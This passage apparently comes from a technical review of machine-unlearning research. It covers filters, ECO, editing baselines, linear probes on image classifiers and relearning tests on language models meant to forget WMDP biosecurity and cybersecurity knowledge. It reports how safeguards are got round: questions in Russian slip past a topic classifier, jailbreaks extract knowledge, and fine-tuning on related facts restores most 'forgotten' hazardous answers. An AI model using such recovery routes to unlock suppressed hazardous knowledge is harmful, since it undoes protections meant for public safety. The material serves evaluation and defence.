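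Filters can also fail. On TOFU, Pan and Wang also tested a simple classifier trained to recognize questions about forgotten authors. It flagged all of these questions in English but only 11% to 20% in Russian. Their own filter, which compares questions using a multilingual model, flagged at least 94% in Russian and about as many when users wrapped the questions in standard jailbreak prompts.

### Corrupting the question

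A refusal reveals a filter, because a reference model retrained without the forbidden data would not refuse. ECO, a method by Liu, Wang and colleagues, avoids refusals. A small classifier estimates the probability that a question falls within the forbidden topic. If the probability is below a threshold, the question goes to the model unchanged. Otherwise ECO corrupts the question's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model), and the model answers the garbled version.

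The strength of the disturbance is a single number, $\sigma$. The aim is to make the model score as the retrained reference would, or, where no reference exists, as someone guessing would. Let $d(\sigma)$ be the average distance from those target scores. ECO treats the model as a black box, tries a slightly larger and a slightly smaller $\sigma$, and moves in the better direction:

$$\sigma_{k+1} = \sigma_k - \eta\,\frac{d(\sigma_k + \mu) - d(\sigma_k - \mu)}{2\mu}.$$

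$\mu$ is the size of the trial change and $\eta$ is the step size. For WMDP, Liu, Wang and colleagues chose $\sigma$ once, on Zephyr-7B with 100 questions written by GPT-4, then reused that value for 100 models of up to 236 billion parameters.

On Zephyr-7B, ECO reduced accuracy from 64.2% to 24.7% in biosecurity, from 43.1% to 24.4% in cybersecurity and from 48.3% to 26.5% in chemistry, which RMU does not target. ECO did not lower the model's MMLU score, while SCRUB lowered it by almost eight points and still left biosecurity accuracy at 43.8%. On the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2, ECO reduced biosecurity accuracy from 76.5% to 23.2%, again with MMLU unchanged.

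General knowledge survives here because ordinary questions reach an unaltered model, and hazardous scores land near 25% because the procedure is designed to put them there. The experiment therefore measures how well the classifier sorts questions. The critique of benchmarks described earlier showed that an early version of the classifier had learned to spot a subject line in the test's format. Liu, Wang and colleagues now train it on synthetic questions instead of the test itself, but the task is still to separate two sets of questions that differ a great deal.

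ECO also passed TOFU's comparison with a retrained reference model almost perfectly, even though everything the model had learned about the invented authors was still in its weights. Researchers who compare only outputs therefore can't tell whether the forgetting takes place in the weights or elsewhere, even when they have a retrained reference.

### Editing facts into refusals

Knowledge editing, a related field, changes single facts in a model, such as who holds an office. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that unlearning can be treated as a special case of editing in which the new answer is "I don't know". They complain that unlearning papers rarely include editing methods as baselines and still rely on gradient ascent and gradient difference, which came from image classification.

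They tested five editing methods. ROME, the classic one, finds a layer that seems to store a fact and makes a small change to its weights. AlphaEdit does the same but restricts the change to directions that should not affect other knowledge. WISE writes its edits into an added side memory. The forget sets were small, with 40 real-world facts that the models had learned in pretraining or 20 invented ones learned in fine-tuning. A simple score combines the word overlap with the right answers on the two sets:

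$$\text{score} = 1 - \text{overlap on forget set} + \text{overlap on retain set}.$$

The ideal score is 2. An unaltered model scores about 1, and so does a model so damaged that it gets nothing right. The scores below are calculated from the overlaps that Li, Wang and colleagues report.

| Method | Pretrained facts, Llama-2-7B | Pretrained facts, Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned facts, Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuned facts, Mistral-7B |
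|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| Preference training toward "I don't know" | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

The researchers conclude that editing is a strong baseline, especially for pretrained knowledge. This holds for Llama-2-7B, where AlphaEdit scored 1.64 on 80 facts, ROME 1.62 and gradient difference 1.60. ROME badly damaged the models at first, and reached that score only after the researchers merged several questions into one edit. On Mistral-7B, gradient difference beat both editing methods on the same facts. It is also the only method in the table that never scores below 1.3.

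The comparison isn't quite even, because gradient difference trains on a retain set and the editing methods don't. The editing methods also gave better refusals. Twenty human raters found WISE's answers more trustworthy than gradient difference's, which were sometimes irrelevant facts. The larger problem for hazardous knowledge is that each edit needs a question and an answer to replace. A developer can write these down for forty facts, but nobody has such a list for a field of biology, and a developer who had one might not want to keep it.

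### Were the language-model baselines tuned fairly?

In Pan and Wang's results above, gradient ascent and NPO reduced MMLU to chance, so the low WMDP scores for these methods aren't evidence of selective forgetting. RMU lowered MMLU by only one point with Zephyr-7B and two with Yi-34B in its designers' tests, but by 15 points with Qwen3-14B and 34 with Llama-3-8B in Pan and Wang's. Pan and Wang used different models and unlearned three subjects in sequence, including chemistry, so their task was harder. But poor tuning could produce the same losses, and a reader can't tell how much of the difference it explains.

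SCRUB's results vary as widely on a single model. On Zephyr-7B, it scored 51% on MMLU in Liu, Wang and colleagues' comparison and about 60% in *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025). The second group presumably applied it less aggressively. Each result is one point on a trade-off between forgetting and usefulness, and finding a method's best point takes a search like Cadet and colleagues'.

*BLUR* tests models on questions that mix forgotten and retained material. Hu and colleagues compared gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, and in some runs added a term to the first two to preserve other outputs. The simpler methods often matched or beat newer ones. On Harry Potter, gradient ascent and NPO gave nearly the same results. Their overlap with the original model's answers was 0.29 and 0.28, respectively, on forget questions, and 0.31 and 0.30 on retain questions.

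On WMDP, a tie between these methods means less. Hu and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the answers, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the original model would have had to choose among at each step. On retain questions, fluent answers from the original model had a perplexity of about 1.4, compared with 108 for gradient ascent and 101 for NPO, so both methods had largely broken the model. SCRUB's perplexity stayed at 2.4, and it preserved the most of the answers it was meant to retain, but also the most of those it was meant to forget. The older methods had one clear advantage over RMU. In a variant of the earlier test that adds a term from the forget text to MMLU questions, gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB scored about as well as before, while RMU fell from 61% to 50%.

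Dorna and colleagues came closest to giving language-model unlearning methods an equal tuning budget, with 27 runs for each of eight methods on TOFU. Gradient difference came last in their comparison, although it was the steadiest method in the editing experiments. The two results are compatible because the editing score rewards a model for getting every forget question wrong, while Dorna and colleagues penalized a model for getting them wrong more often than a retrained reference would. Equal tuning therefore reveals little about which method is best until researchers agree on the target, and on WMDP the only target they have is chance accuracy. Cadet and colleagues could tune image classifiers toward a retrained reference in every setting, but doing the same for hazardous knowledge would require a language model pretrained on filtered data.

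Testing against well-tuned simple methods is as necessary for language models as it was for classifiers, perhaps more so, because untuned baselines for language models often produce gibberish. Nobody has shown that training on retained data, the simple method that did best for classifiers, removes hazardous knowledge from language models, and the evidence on whether it removes memorized text is mixed.

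### A baseline that forgets nothing

The obvious objection to counting filters as baselines is that they leave the forget set's influence in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. Pan and Wang concede this about their own method. Liu, Wang and colleagues aim only for "weak unlearning", a match in outputs, because they assume that users don't have access to the weights.

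Thaker and colleagues accept the point but reply that most benchmarks can't detect the difference. If a system with intact weights can pass a benchmark that checks only outputs, then passing it is no evidence that another method removed anything from the weights. They ask for tests that separate the two kinds of method. They also note that nobody had conclusively shown fine-tuning to be harder to undo than a filter is to evade. And if a company deletes someone's data from a model whose earlier weights are already public, they add, changing the current weights won't remove the data from the earlier ones.

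This reply seems right as a criticism of benchmarks, but whether it holds as an argument about safety depends on who has the model. If a company controls access, as WMDP's designers assumed, a filter is a direct alternative to RMU, and RMU's damage to virology knowledge is justified only if RMU resists attacks that a filter would not. Thaker and colleagues did not test such attacks, because they assumed that users ask ordinary questions and don't try to break the system. Once the weights are public, the filter offers no protection, while a method that changes the weights could at least make the knowledge harder for an attacker to recover. A WMDP score doesn't measure that difficulty. Measuring it requires a test that an intact model behind a filter is certain to fail, such as a linear probe of the activations or a brief relearning run on the bare weights.

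## What stays inside an image classifier after its outputs change?

An image classifier can stop predicting a class while the features it computes for that class stay the same. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into airplanes, birds and cats. Its earlier layers reduce each picture to three features, one each for rigid wings, feathers and fur. Its last layer gives each class a score equal to the matching feature plus a constant, the bias, which starts at zero. To make the classifier "forget" airplanes, we lower the airplane bias to −10 and change nothing else.

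| Picture | Features (wings, feathers, fur) | Scores before (airplane, bird, cat) | Scores after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 4, 1, 0 | 4, 1, 0 | −6, 1, 0 |
| Bird | 1, 4, 0 | 1, 4, 0 | −9, 4, 0 |
| Cat | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 1, 4 | −10, 1, 4 |

The classifier now labels the airplane as a bird, and its probability for "airplane" falls from 94% to below 0.1%. Its accuracy on airplanes is zero, as it would be for a reference model retrained without the airplane class, and it still classifies birds and cats correctly. But the features in the second column have not changed. Anyone with some labeled pictures can train a linear probe, in effect a new last layer, on those features and separate all three classes again.

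### What a probe recovers

Several published unlearning methods come close to doing this. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed whole classes from classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They froze each unlearned model's features and trained a new last layer on the full dataset, including the forgotten class. They also tried a simpler rule that assigns each picture to the class whose average features are nearest. The table shows accuracy on unseen pictures of the forgotten class after they removed one CIFAR-10 class, averaged over all ten choices.

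| Model | Own output | Linear probe | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Random relabeling | 0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |

Random relabeling appears to cause complete forgetting in the first column and almost none in the second. In one run that Gao and colleagues followed step by step, output accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few updates, while probe accuracy hardly changed for the rest of the run.

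A high probe score alone doesn't show that a model has kept information about the forgotten class. The retrained reference in the last row never saw that class, yet a probe on its features gets 77% of those pictures right. Features that a model learns to tell birds from ships and trucks also help separate airplanes, and the probe learns the missing label from its own training. So only about 15 of random relabeling's 92.5 points could be evidence of retained information, and SCRUB and NegGrad+ score below the reference. On CIFAR-100, with one class removed, the reference reaches 85% and random relabeling only 79%.

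The reference's 85% is higher than the original model's 75%, probably because the reference never learned to pack the forgotten class's training pictures tightly together, so the new last layer has to assign them a wider region. Part of that region is taken from the other classes, whose accuracy falls from 76% to 74%. The CIFAR-100 figures come from only five choices of class and vary widely between them, so a difference of six points may be due to chance.

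The evidence for retained information is stronger when many classes go at once. These are the probe accuracies on the forgotten classes:

| Classes removed | Original | Retrained reference | Random relabeling | SCRUB | NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 92.5% | 74.8% | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 94.0% | 67.3% | 90.3% | 78.2% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 75.0% | 85.2% | 79.0% | 72.4% | 67.2% |
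| CIFAR-100, 10 | 75.9% | 60.9% | 72.1% | 66.9% | 62.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | 60.8% | 46.4% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 | 66.1% | 30.4% | 57.8% | 56.9% | 54.7% |

With 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes removed, all three methods score at least 24 points above the reference and within 12 points of the original. The reference probably does worse here because it was trained without related classes too. The ten CIFAR-100 classes, for instance, form two groups of similar things, so the reference had fewer similar classes to learn useful features from. The unlearned models had learned their features before unlearning began.

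### How the last layer turns away

Gao and colleagues explain the difference between outputs and features by what they call feature-classifier misalignment. Late in training, a classifier tends toward a state known as neural collapse. The features of each class gather around the class average, and the last layer's weights for that class point in the same direction as the average. With $w_k$ for the weights of class $k$, $\mu_k$ for its average features and $\mu_G$ for the average over all classes, the misalignment is

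$$\left\lVert \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert} - \frac{\mu_k-\mu_G}{\lVert \mu_k-\mu_G\rVert} \right\rVert .$$

The distance between the two directions is 0 when they are the same and 2 when they are opposite. After unlearning, this distance stayed low for the retained classes and rose sharply for the forgotten one.

They also proved that this is the best solution in an idealized case, where the original model has fully collapsed, its class averages stay fixed, and training raises the loss on the forgotten class while lowering it on the others. The forgotten class's weights then end up pointing directly away from that class's average, so the model can't give any picture of the class its label. The proof assumes that features don't change, so it shows only that a model can stop outputting a class without any change in its features.

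In an experiment that supports this, Gao and colleagues let the unlearning methods update only the last layer, and most did about as well as when they updated the whole network. On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, last-layer random relabeling gave 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 93.4% on the rest, while the full version gave 0% and 92.9%. Goel and colleagues had found the same weakness in the class-removal test. Full-network methods do change the features to some extent, though, since SCRUB and NegGrad+ lowered the probe's accuracy.

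The proposed remedy is to replace the last layer's weights with the current average features of each class at the start of each pass through the data, then freeze them. The unlearning method can then change only the earlier layers, so it has to move the forgotten class's features to change the outputs. UNSIR, an older method, trains on noise designed to damage performance on the forgotten class, then repairs performance on the others. These are the results for one CIFAR-10 class.

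| Method with the remedy | Retained classes, output | Forgotten class, output | Forgotten class, probe | Probe without the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabeling | 94.3% | 80.7% | 85.7% | 92.5% |
| SalUn | 94.3% | 78.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 91.9% | 54.5% | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| SCRUB | 92.5% | 33.8% | 60.7% | 74.8% |
| UNSIR | 91.8% | 12.9% | 31.2% | 85.3% |

After the remedy, probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 86% for random relabeling and 85% for SalUn, both above the retrained reference's 77%. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' statement that the remedy consistently brings probe accuracy well below the reference. Those two models also still correctly label about four in five of the images they were supposed to forget, so they fail even the ordinary output test. UNSIR's probe accuracy changes the most, to 31%. That is too far below the reference if the aim is to match retraining,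 though a developer who wants to remove an ability might prefer it.

### The gap over a retrained model

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, build the control into the score itself. Their framework, MIRAGE, trains a probe to answer one yes-or-no question, whether a picture belongs to the forgotten class, and subtracts the result for a retrained model:

$$\Delta = \text{probe accuracy (unlearned)} - \text{probe accuracy (retrained)}.$$

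They call $\Delta$ the forgetting gap. Their setting is vertical federated learning, in which several organizations each hold part of every example, such as half of an image. Each organization computes features from its part and sends them to the one that holds the labels. Information left in the features is a practical problem here because other parties see the features directly.

On six of the seven datasets, the retrained model's probe accuracy ranged from 54% to 83%. On the seventh, handwritten digits, every method scored above 97%, so the comparison was uninformative. Among methods that fully changed the outputs, the largest gap was on chest X-rays of COVID-19 and other conditions. Boundary unlearning, which shifts the border between classes, reduced the model's accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, but the probe was still right 94.7% of the time, about 15 points more than on the retrained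 model. Longer training didn't narrow this gap, which was 15.9 points after both one and 20 passes of unlearning, while accuracy on the retained classes fell from 89% to 68%. On CIFAR-10 the gap shrank from 4.4 points to 0.6, but by then the model classified only 22% of the retained pictures correctly.

A negative gap isn't necessarily a good result either. The method whose setup Yu and colleagues had adopted scored 9 points below the retrained model on the X-rays, but its accuracy on the retained classes was 34%, compared with 93% after retraining. It had damaged the features in general. None of the seven methods achieved all three goals of keeping the model useful, changing its outputs and closing the gap. Yu and colleagues call this a trilemma, but add that it is a pattern in their results and not a proof that achieving all three is impossible.

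### Recovering a class without its pictures

A probe learns from labeled pictures of the forgotten class, so it may build a new category instead of finding an old one. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, avoid this by using no real pictures at all until the final test. Their audit needs the unlearned model's weights and the name of the forgotten class:

1. Generate random feature vectors and let the model's last layer assign each one to a class.
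2. For each retained class, keep the vectors that the layer assigns to it most confidently as artificial examples of that class. Relabel the least confident ones as the forgotten class.
3. Train only the last layer on these artificial examples, then test the model on real pictures.

They combine two results into a relearning score. Let $R_f$ be the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, and $R_r$ be one minus any fall in accuracy on the retained classes. The score is their harmonic mean,

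$$RS = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f},$$

which is low if the forgotten class doesn't return or if it returns only by taking over the others. They subtract the score of a model retrained without the same class. Their main results are the worst cases over ten classes, but the averages give a better idea of what usually happens. Before the audit, every model below averaged under 9% on the forgotten class. Afterwards they averaged:

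| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 33% | 47% | 39% |
| SCRUB | 33% | 75% | 36% |
| NegGrad+ | 23% | 69% | 31% |
| SalUn | 81% | 36% | 23% |
| DELETE | 95% | 61% | 34% |
| Bad Teacher | 96% | 97% | 44% |

Even the retrained reference recognizes a third of the CIFAR-10 class after training on random vectors, so Dehghani and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of leftover structure only where it exceeds the reference's. By that standard, DELETE and Bad Teacher left a lot of structure behind on CIFAR-10, while SCRUB left none that was detectable. But a method's result on one dataset does little to predict its result on another. The order changes on CIFAR-100, where SCRUB is 28 points above the reference and SalUn is below it. On Tiny-ImageNet, most of the averages are close to the reference or under it.

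The audit assigns the forgotten label to images on which the model's predictions are uncertain. This works partly because models tend to make uncertain predictions on images from a class they no longer predict, but it could inflate the score for some methods. Bad Teacher, for example, trains the model to imitate an incompetent network on the forget set, which would make its predictions on those images uncertain. The recovered accuracy may then come partly from uncertainty that unlearning introduced, and not only from what the model learned before unlearning.

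### Changing the middle layers

If the last layer is where most methods make their change, an obvious response is to train the earlier layers to forget as well. Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, attach small extra networks at three intermediate depths of a classifier, and train it to forget there and in its final features. At each of these four depths $l$, let $z^l_i$ be the features of picture $i$, scaled to length one, and let $L_r^l$ be the loss on the retain set. Up to a constant factor, they minimize

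$$\sum_{l} w_l\left[-\underset{i\in D_f,\,j\in D_r}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{z^l_i\cdot z^l_j}{\tau} \;+\; L_r^l\right],$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant and the weights $w_l$ are larger for deeper layers. The first term pulls forgotten pictures in among the retained ones, so that they no longer form a group of their own. The second keeps the retained classes apart.

The paper measures the result with an index of how much the later layers reveal about the forgotten labels, which is 0 for a retrained model and 1 for the original. After removing 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the new method scored 0.05. Contrastive unlearning, which applies a similar loss at only one layer, scored 0.40, and SCRUB scored 0.70. On CIFAR-100, with ten classes removed, the new method scored 0.29 and contrastive unlearning 0.54. But the new method was less accurate on unseen pictures of the retained ImageNet classes.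 It classified 73.8% of them correctly, compared with 75.5% for contrastive unlearning and 77.6% for the retrained model.

Their other measure is harder to interpret. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how two models arrange the same pictures in feature space. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' centered features for those pictures, then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

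where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 when the arrangements match apart from rotation and scale. Lee and colleagues compare each unlearned model with the original and count a lower value as better. On ImageNet, theirs scored 0.39. But the retrained model scored 0.86, so retraining leaves the arrangement mostly as it was, and the new method changed it much more than forgetting required. DUCK, an older method with 0.90, is closer to the reference on this measure. Yu and colleagues' X-ray experiment has a similar problem, since the retrained model there resembled the original slightly more (0.98) than the model after boundary unlearning did (0.96).

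Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compare unlearned models with retrained ones instead. They trained ten reference models that differed only in random seed, to measure how much retraining varies by itself. On pictures of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, the references' CKA with one another was between 0.78 and 0.84. All seven unlearned models fell below this range, with SCRUB at 0.52. The original model scored 0.58, so by this measure SCRUB had made the model less similar to the retrained ones. Another retrained model, held out as a check, fell within the normal range on five of six measures, and the result on the sixth was inconclusive.

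A model can differ from a retrained one without having kept anything of the forgotten class, so they also ran a relearning test with five pictures of that class. Seven of the ten retrained reference models learned to recognize at least 90% of unseen pictures of the class, after 44 to 48 passes through the data. Models unlearned with SSD reached that level in 25 to 35 passes, and two of the three unlearned with POUR-D, a newer method that works on the features, took 15 or 16. These models also stayed above 76% on the retained classes, where the references had dropped to between 36% and 58%. SCRUB took only four or five passes but then got every retained picture wrong, so its quick recovery means little. The distance between a model's features and a retrained model's is evidently a poor guide to whether the class will come back. Amnesiac, the 2021 version of random relabeling, was among the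 models least like the references, with a CKA of 0.09, yet it never recovered the class.

### Single pictures that come back

Linear probes don't help when the forget set is a random selection of individual images. Yu and colleagues had models forget a random 5% or 10% of their training data, and their probes did no better than chance on any of these models or on the retrained model. Images of a single class cluster together in feature space, but images don't cluster by whether they were in the training set.

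In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used relearning to test whether models had unlearned individual pictures. Their forget set was 500 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 airplanes. After unlearning, they trained each model for ten more passes on the retain set, mixed with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten airplanes, and then measured its accuracy on forgotten airplanes left out of this training. They did the same with a retrained reference model.

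How clearly the unlearned models differed from the retrained reference depended on the choice of airplanes. The reference labeled nearly all of the 500 most typical airplanes correctly from the start, and the unlearned models behaved much like it. A random 500 gave almost the same result, because most airplanes are typical. So Siddiqui and colleagues concentrated on the 500 most atypical ones, which models usually get wrong unless they have trained on them. The reference labeled just under half of these correctly.

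SCRUB, random relabeling and circuit breakers (a method for language models that pushes activations away from their original values) lowered accuracy on the atypical airplanes to around 50%, close to the reference model's. When Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the models on the retain set alone, accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100%, although the models saw none of them again. The reference model's accuracy did not change. The contrast was as stark for 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes, where even training on 100 of them did not improve the reference model's accuracy on the rest.

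This recovery is stronger evidence than a high probe score, because the extra training contained nothing about the forgotten pictures and the reference went through the same training without improving. The information must therefore have been in the weights. A simple membership attack had missed it, with an accuracy of 51.6% on the SCRUB model and 52.2% on the reference, both close to chance. A developer who continues training on the permitted data could also restore the information by accident, without any attacker.

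The retain set seems to contribute to the recovery of forgotten images. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced it with pictures the model had never trained on, the model recovered the forgotten airplanes somewhat less fully, especially when the mix contained few or none of them.

### How far the weights have moved

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable models had stayed too close to the original. They measured the straight-line distance between the original weights $\theta_o$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$, $\lVert\theta_u-\theta_o\rVert_2$. SCRUB, random relabeling and circuit breakers had moved the weights only a short way. L1-sparse and fine-tuning with weight decay, which both add a penalty that shrinks the weights, had moved them farther and resisted relearning better. Fine-tuning without such a penalty failed to make the model forget these airplanes at all, though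 it did very well in Cadet and colleagues' comparison, where the forget sets were random pictures.

They also tested linear mode connectivity, which asks what lies on the line between two models. They mixed the weights in varying proportions,

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_o + t\,\theta_u, \qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

and measured the accuracy of each mixture. Between the original and the retrained reference, accuracy collapses partway along, even though both started from the same random weights. Between the original and the SCRUB model there is no such collapse. That fits a simple picture of relearning. The original model's weights suit the retain set very well, and if nothing stands between them and the unlearned weights, more training on the retain set can lead back toward them.

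Neither measurement proves that a model has forgotten. For example, reordering the neurons within a layer can move the weights a long way without changing what the model computes. Still, Siddiqui and colleagues found that distance predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the other measurement did.

They then designed three methods to separate the unlearned model from the original:

- Weight distortion adds random noise to all the weights and then fine-tunes on the retain set.
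- Distance regularization minimizes $L_r(\theta)-\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_o\rVert_2$, which rewards the model for moving away from the original while it continues to fit the retain set.
- Connectivity-based fine-tuning minimizes the retain loss while raising the loss of the model halfway between the current and original weights, to create a barrier between them.

Weight distortion and distance regularization resisted relearning much better than the older methods. The barrier method was less resistant on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it acts on outputs and changes the weights only indirectly, but it did resist relearning on CIFAR-100.

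Resistance came at a price, and the most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy. This table compares weight distortion with fine-tuning with weight decay on the atypical airplanes:

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Test accuracy | Forgotten airplanes | Test accuracy after relearning | Forgotten airplanes after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 1 | 93.8% | 100% | 93.7% | 100% |
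| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 100 | 88.2% | 41.8% | 92.8% | 66.1% |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 84.5% | 43.5% | 90.1% | 61.1% |
| Weight distortion | 100 | 86.0% | 45.8% | 89.6% | 58.6% |

After unlearning with weight distortion, relearning on only the retain set still raised accuracy on the forgotten airplanes by 13 points or more, so some information had survived. The method's big advantage is speed, because one pass works nearly as well as 100. The 100-pass runs took about two and a half hours, compared with three hours to train the original model, so a developer who needed that many passes might as well retrain.

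The new methods were also sensitive to the setup. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, SCRUB rose from 86% to 93% after training on the retain set, while the reference was at 64%. Distance regularization ended at 74%, better than SCRUB but still ten points too high. It lost its resistance when Siddiqui and colleagues moved to a network with twice as many weights and kept the old settings, which they suspect were the cause.

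TAR was built to protect language models against relearning, but in image classifiers it added no resistance when applied on top of SCRUB, circuit breakers or weight distortion. Distance regularization and the barrier method, applied the same way, made SCRUB and circuit breakers more resistant.

Rounding the weights to fewer bits can restore forgotten material in a language model, but it had no such effect on these classifiers. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes stayed level until the weights were down to about eight bits, when the whole model failed and labeled every picture as an airplane. This made its accuracy on the forgotten airplanes look perfect. Siddiqui and colleagues think model size explains the difference. Unlearning spread over billions of weights may change each one so little that rounding undoes the change.

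## Is hazardous knowledge removed from language models or only suppressed?

Common unlearning methods mostly suppress hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. When researchers train an unlearned language model on some of the facts it was supposed to lose, it usually regains most of the others as well. The main weakness in this evidence is that the tests on hazardous knowledge had no comparison model retrained without the hazardous data, so some of what returns could be ordinary biology or skill at answering test questions.

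A low benchmark score doesn't show that knowledge has been removed, since filters can produce one without changing any weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, also without changing weights, by redirecting activations while the model ran. Linear probes found a lot of information in image classifiers but are less useful for language models. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, although other researchers have extracted the knowledge from such models with jailbreaks. RMU scrambles the activations on hazardous text, so a probe may find little in them even if the weights still store the facts.

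### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a test for information in the weights. Suppose a model knows the year a king took the throne and the year a bridge opened. Learning one of these tells it nothing about the other. The test uses hundreds of such facts:

1. Divide the facts at random into training facts and held-out facts.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
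3. Train the unlearned model on the training facts.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out facts.

If unlearning removed the held-out facts, training the model on other facts from the same group can't restore them, because the training facts don't contain them. If unlearning only taught the model to withhold the whole group, that training may lead it to reveal the held-out facts too.

The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if

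$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Someone who inspected the unlearned weights would then learn nothing about whether, say, the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. High accuracy on held-out facts shows that the mutual information is above zero, but low accuracy doesn't show that it is zero.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of multiple-choice questions, with 628 training facts and 157 held-out facts at a time:

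| Questions | Where the model learned the answers | Why the training facts shouldn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Years of 20th-century events | pretraining | each event has its own date |
| MMLU | pretraining | training and held-out questions cover different subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | pretraining | near-duplicates and questions that test a skill are gone |
| Random birthdays | fine-tuning | names and birth years are random |

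The filter for WMDP kept only 785 of the 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, and most of those it dropped were probably fine.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on false statements made from the wrong answer options. Each method was set to a strength that lowered the model's accuracy on material it should keep by no more than 5%.

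### What came back

Gradient difference and RMU clearly lowered accuracy, and training on the false statements lowered it less. Training on the other facts then restored most of the lost accuracy. Deeb and Roger gave the unlearned model and the original model the same extra training, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts by the original's. For knowledge from pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% with every method.

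The ratio makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it was, because it includes answers the model could get right by guessing. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions and the recovered model scores 57%, the ratio is $57/65 \approx 88\%$. Guessing alone gives 25%, so a model that recovered nothing and guessed every answer would still have a ratio of 38%. After subtracting 25 points from each score, the original model is 40 points above chance and the recovered model is 32, so 80% of the knowledge in this example has returned, which is still most of it.

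Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On questions about years, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to retain fell to 25%, yet after retraining its accuracy on the facts it was meant to forget was still high. The need to protect other knowledge therefore doesn't explain why these methods failed to remove the facts.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They also tried MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of some of the model's components away from their original direction, and a version with two additions, CIR and MCU. The number before each arrow is accuracy after unlearning, and the number after it is accuracy after training on the other facts.

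| Held-out questions | Original | RMU | MLP Breaking | MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| Biosecurity | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 27.0% → 51.5% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

With chance accuracy subtracted, the RMU models regained about 91% of their original accuracy on cybersecurity and years but 64% on biosecurity, so recovery was less uniform than a single figure of 88% suggests. Unlearning had also lowered these models' MMLU scores by 8 to 20 points, a large loss given that the forgetting didn't last.

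Attacks by Łucki and colleagues, by Che and colleagues (2024) and in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* have likewise restored much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. More recent results on WMDP are similar. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of several well-known methods could prevent a model from relearning biosecurity, though the training questions were not filtered for overlap with the test, so the model may have learned some of the answers from them. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) compared methods from the same starting accuracy of about 40% and found that its proposed method slowed recovery but did not stop it.

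### Facts added by fine-tuning

For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery ratio was below 35% after unlearning with gradient difference or false statements. Since the original model can't score above 100%, the recovered accuracy must also have been below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same training, so hardly anything was left to recover. After unlearning with RMU, however, most of the birthdays could be recovered.

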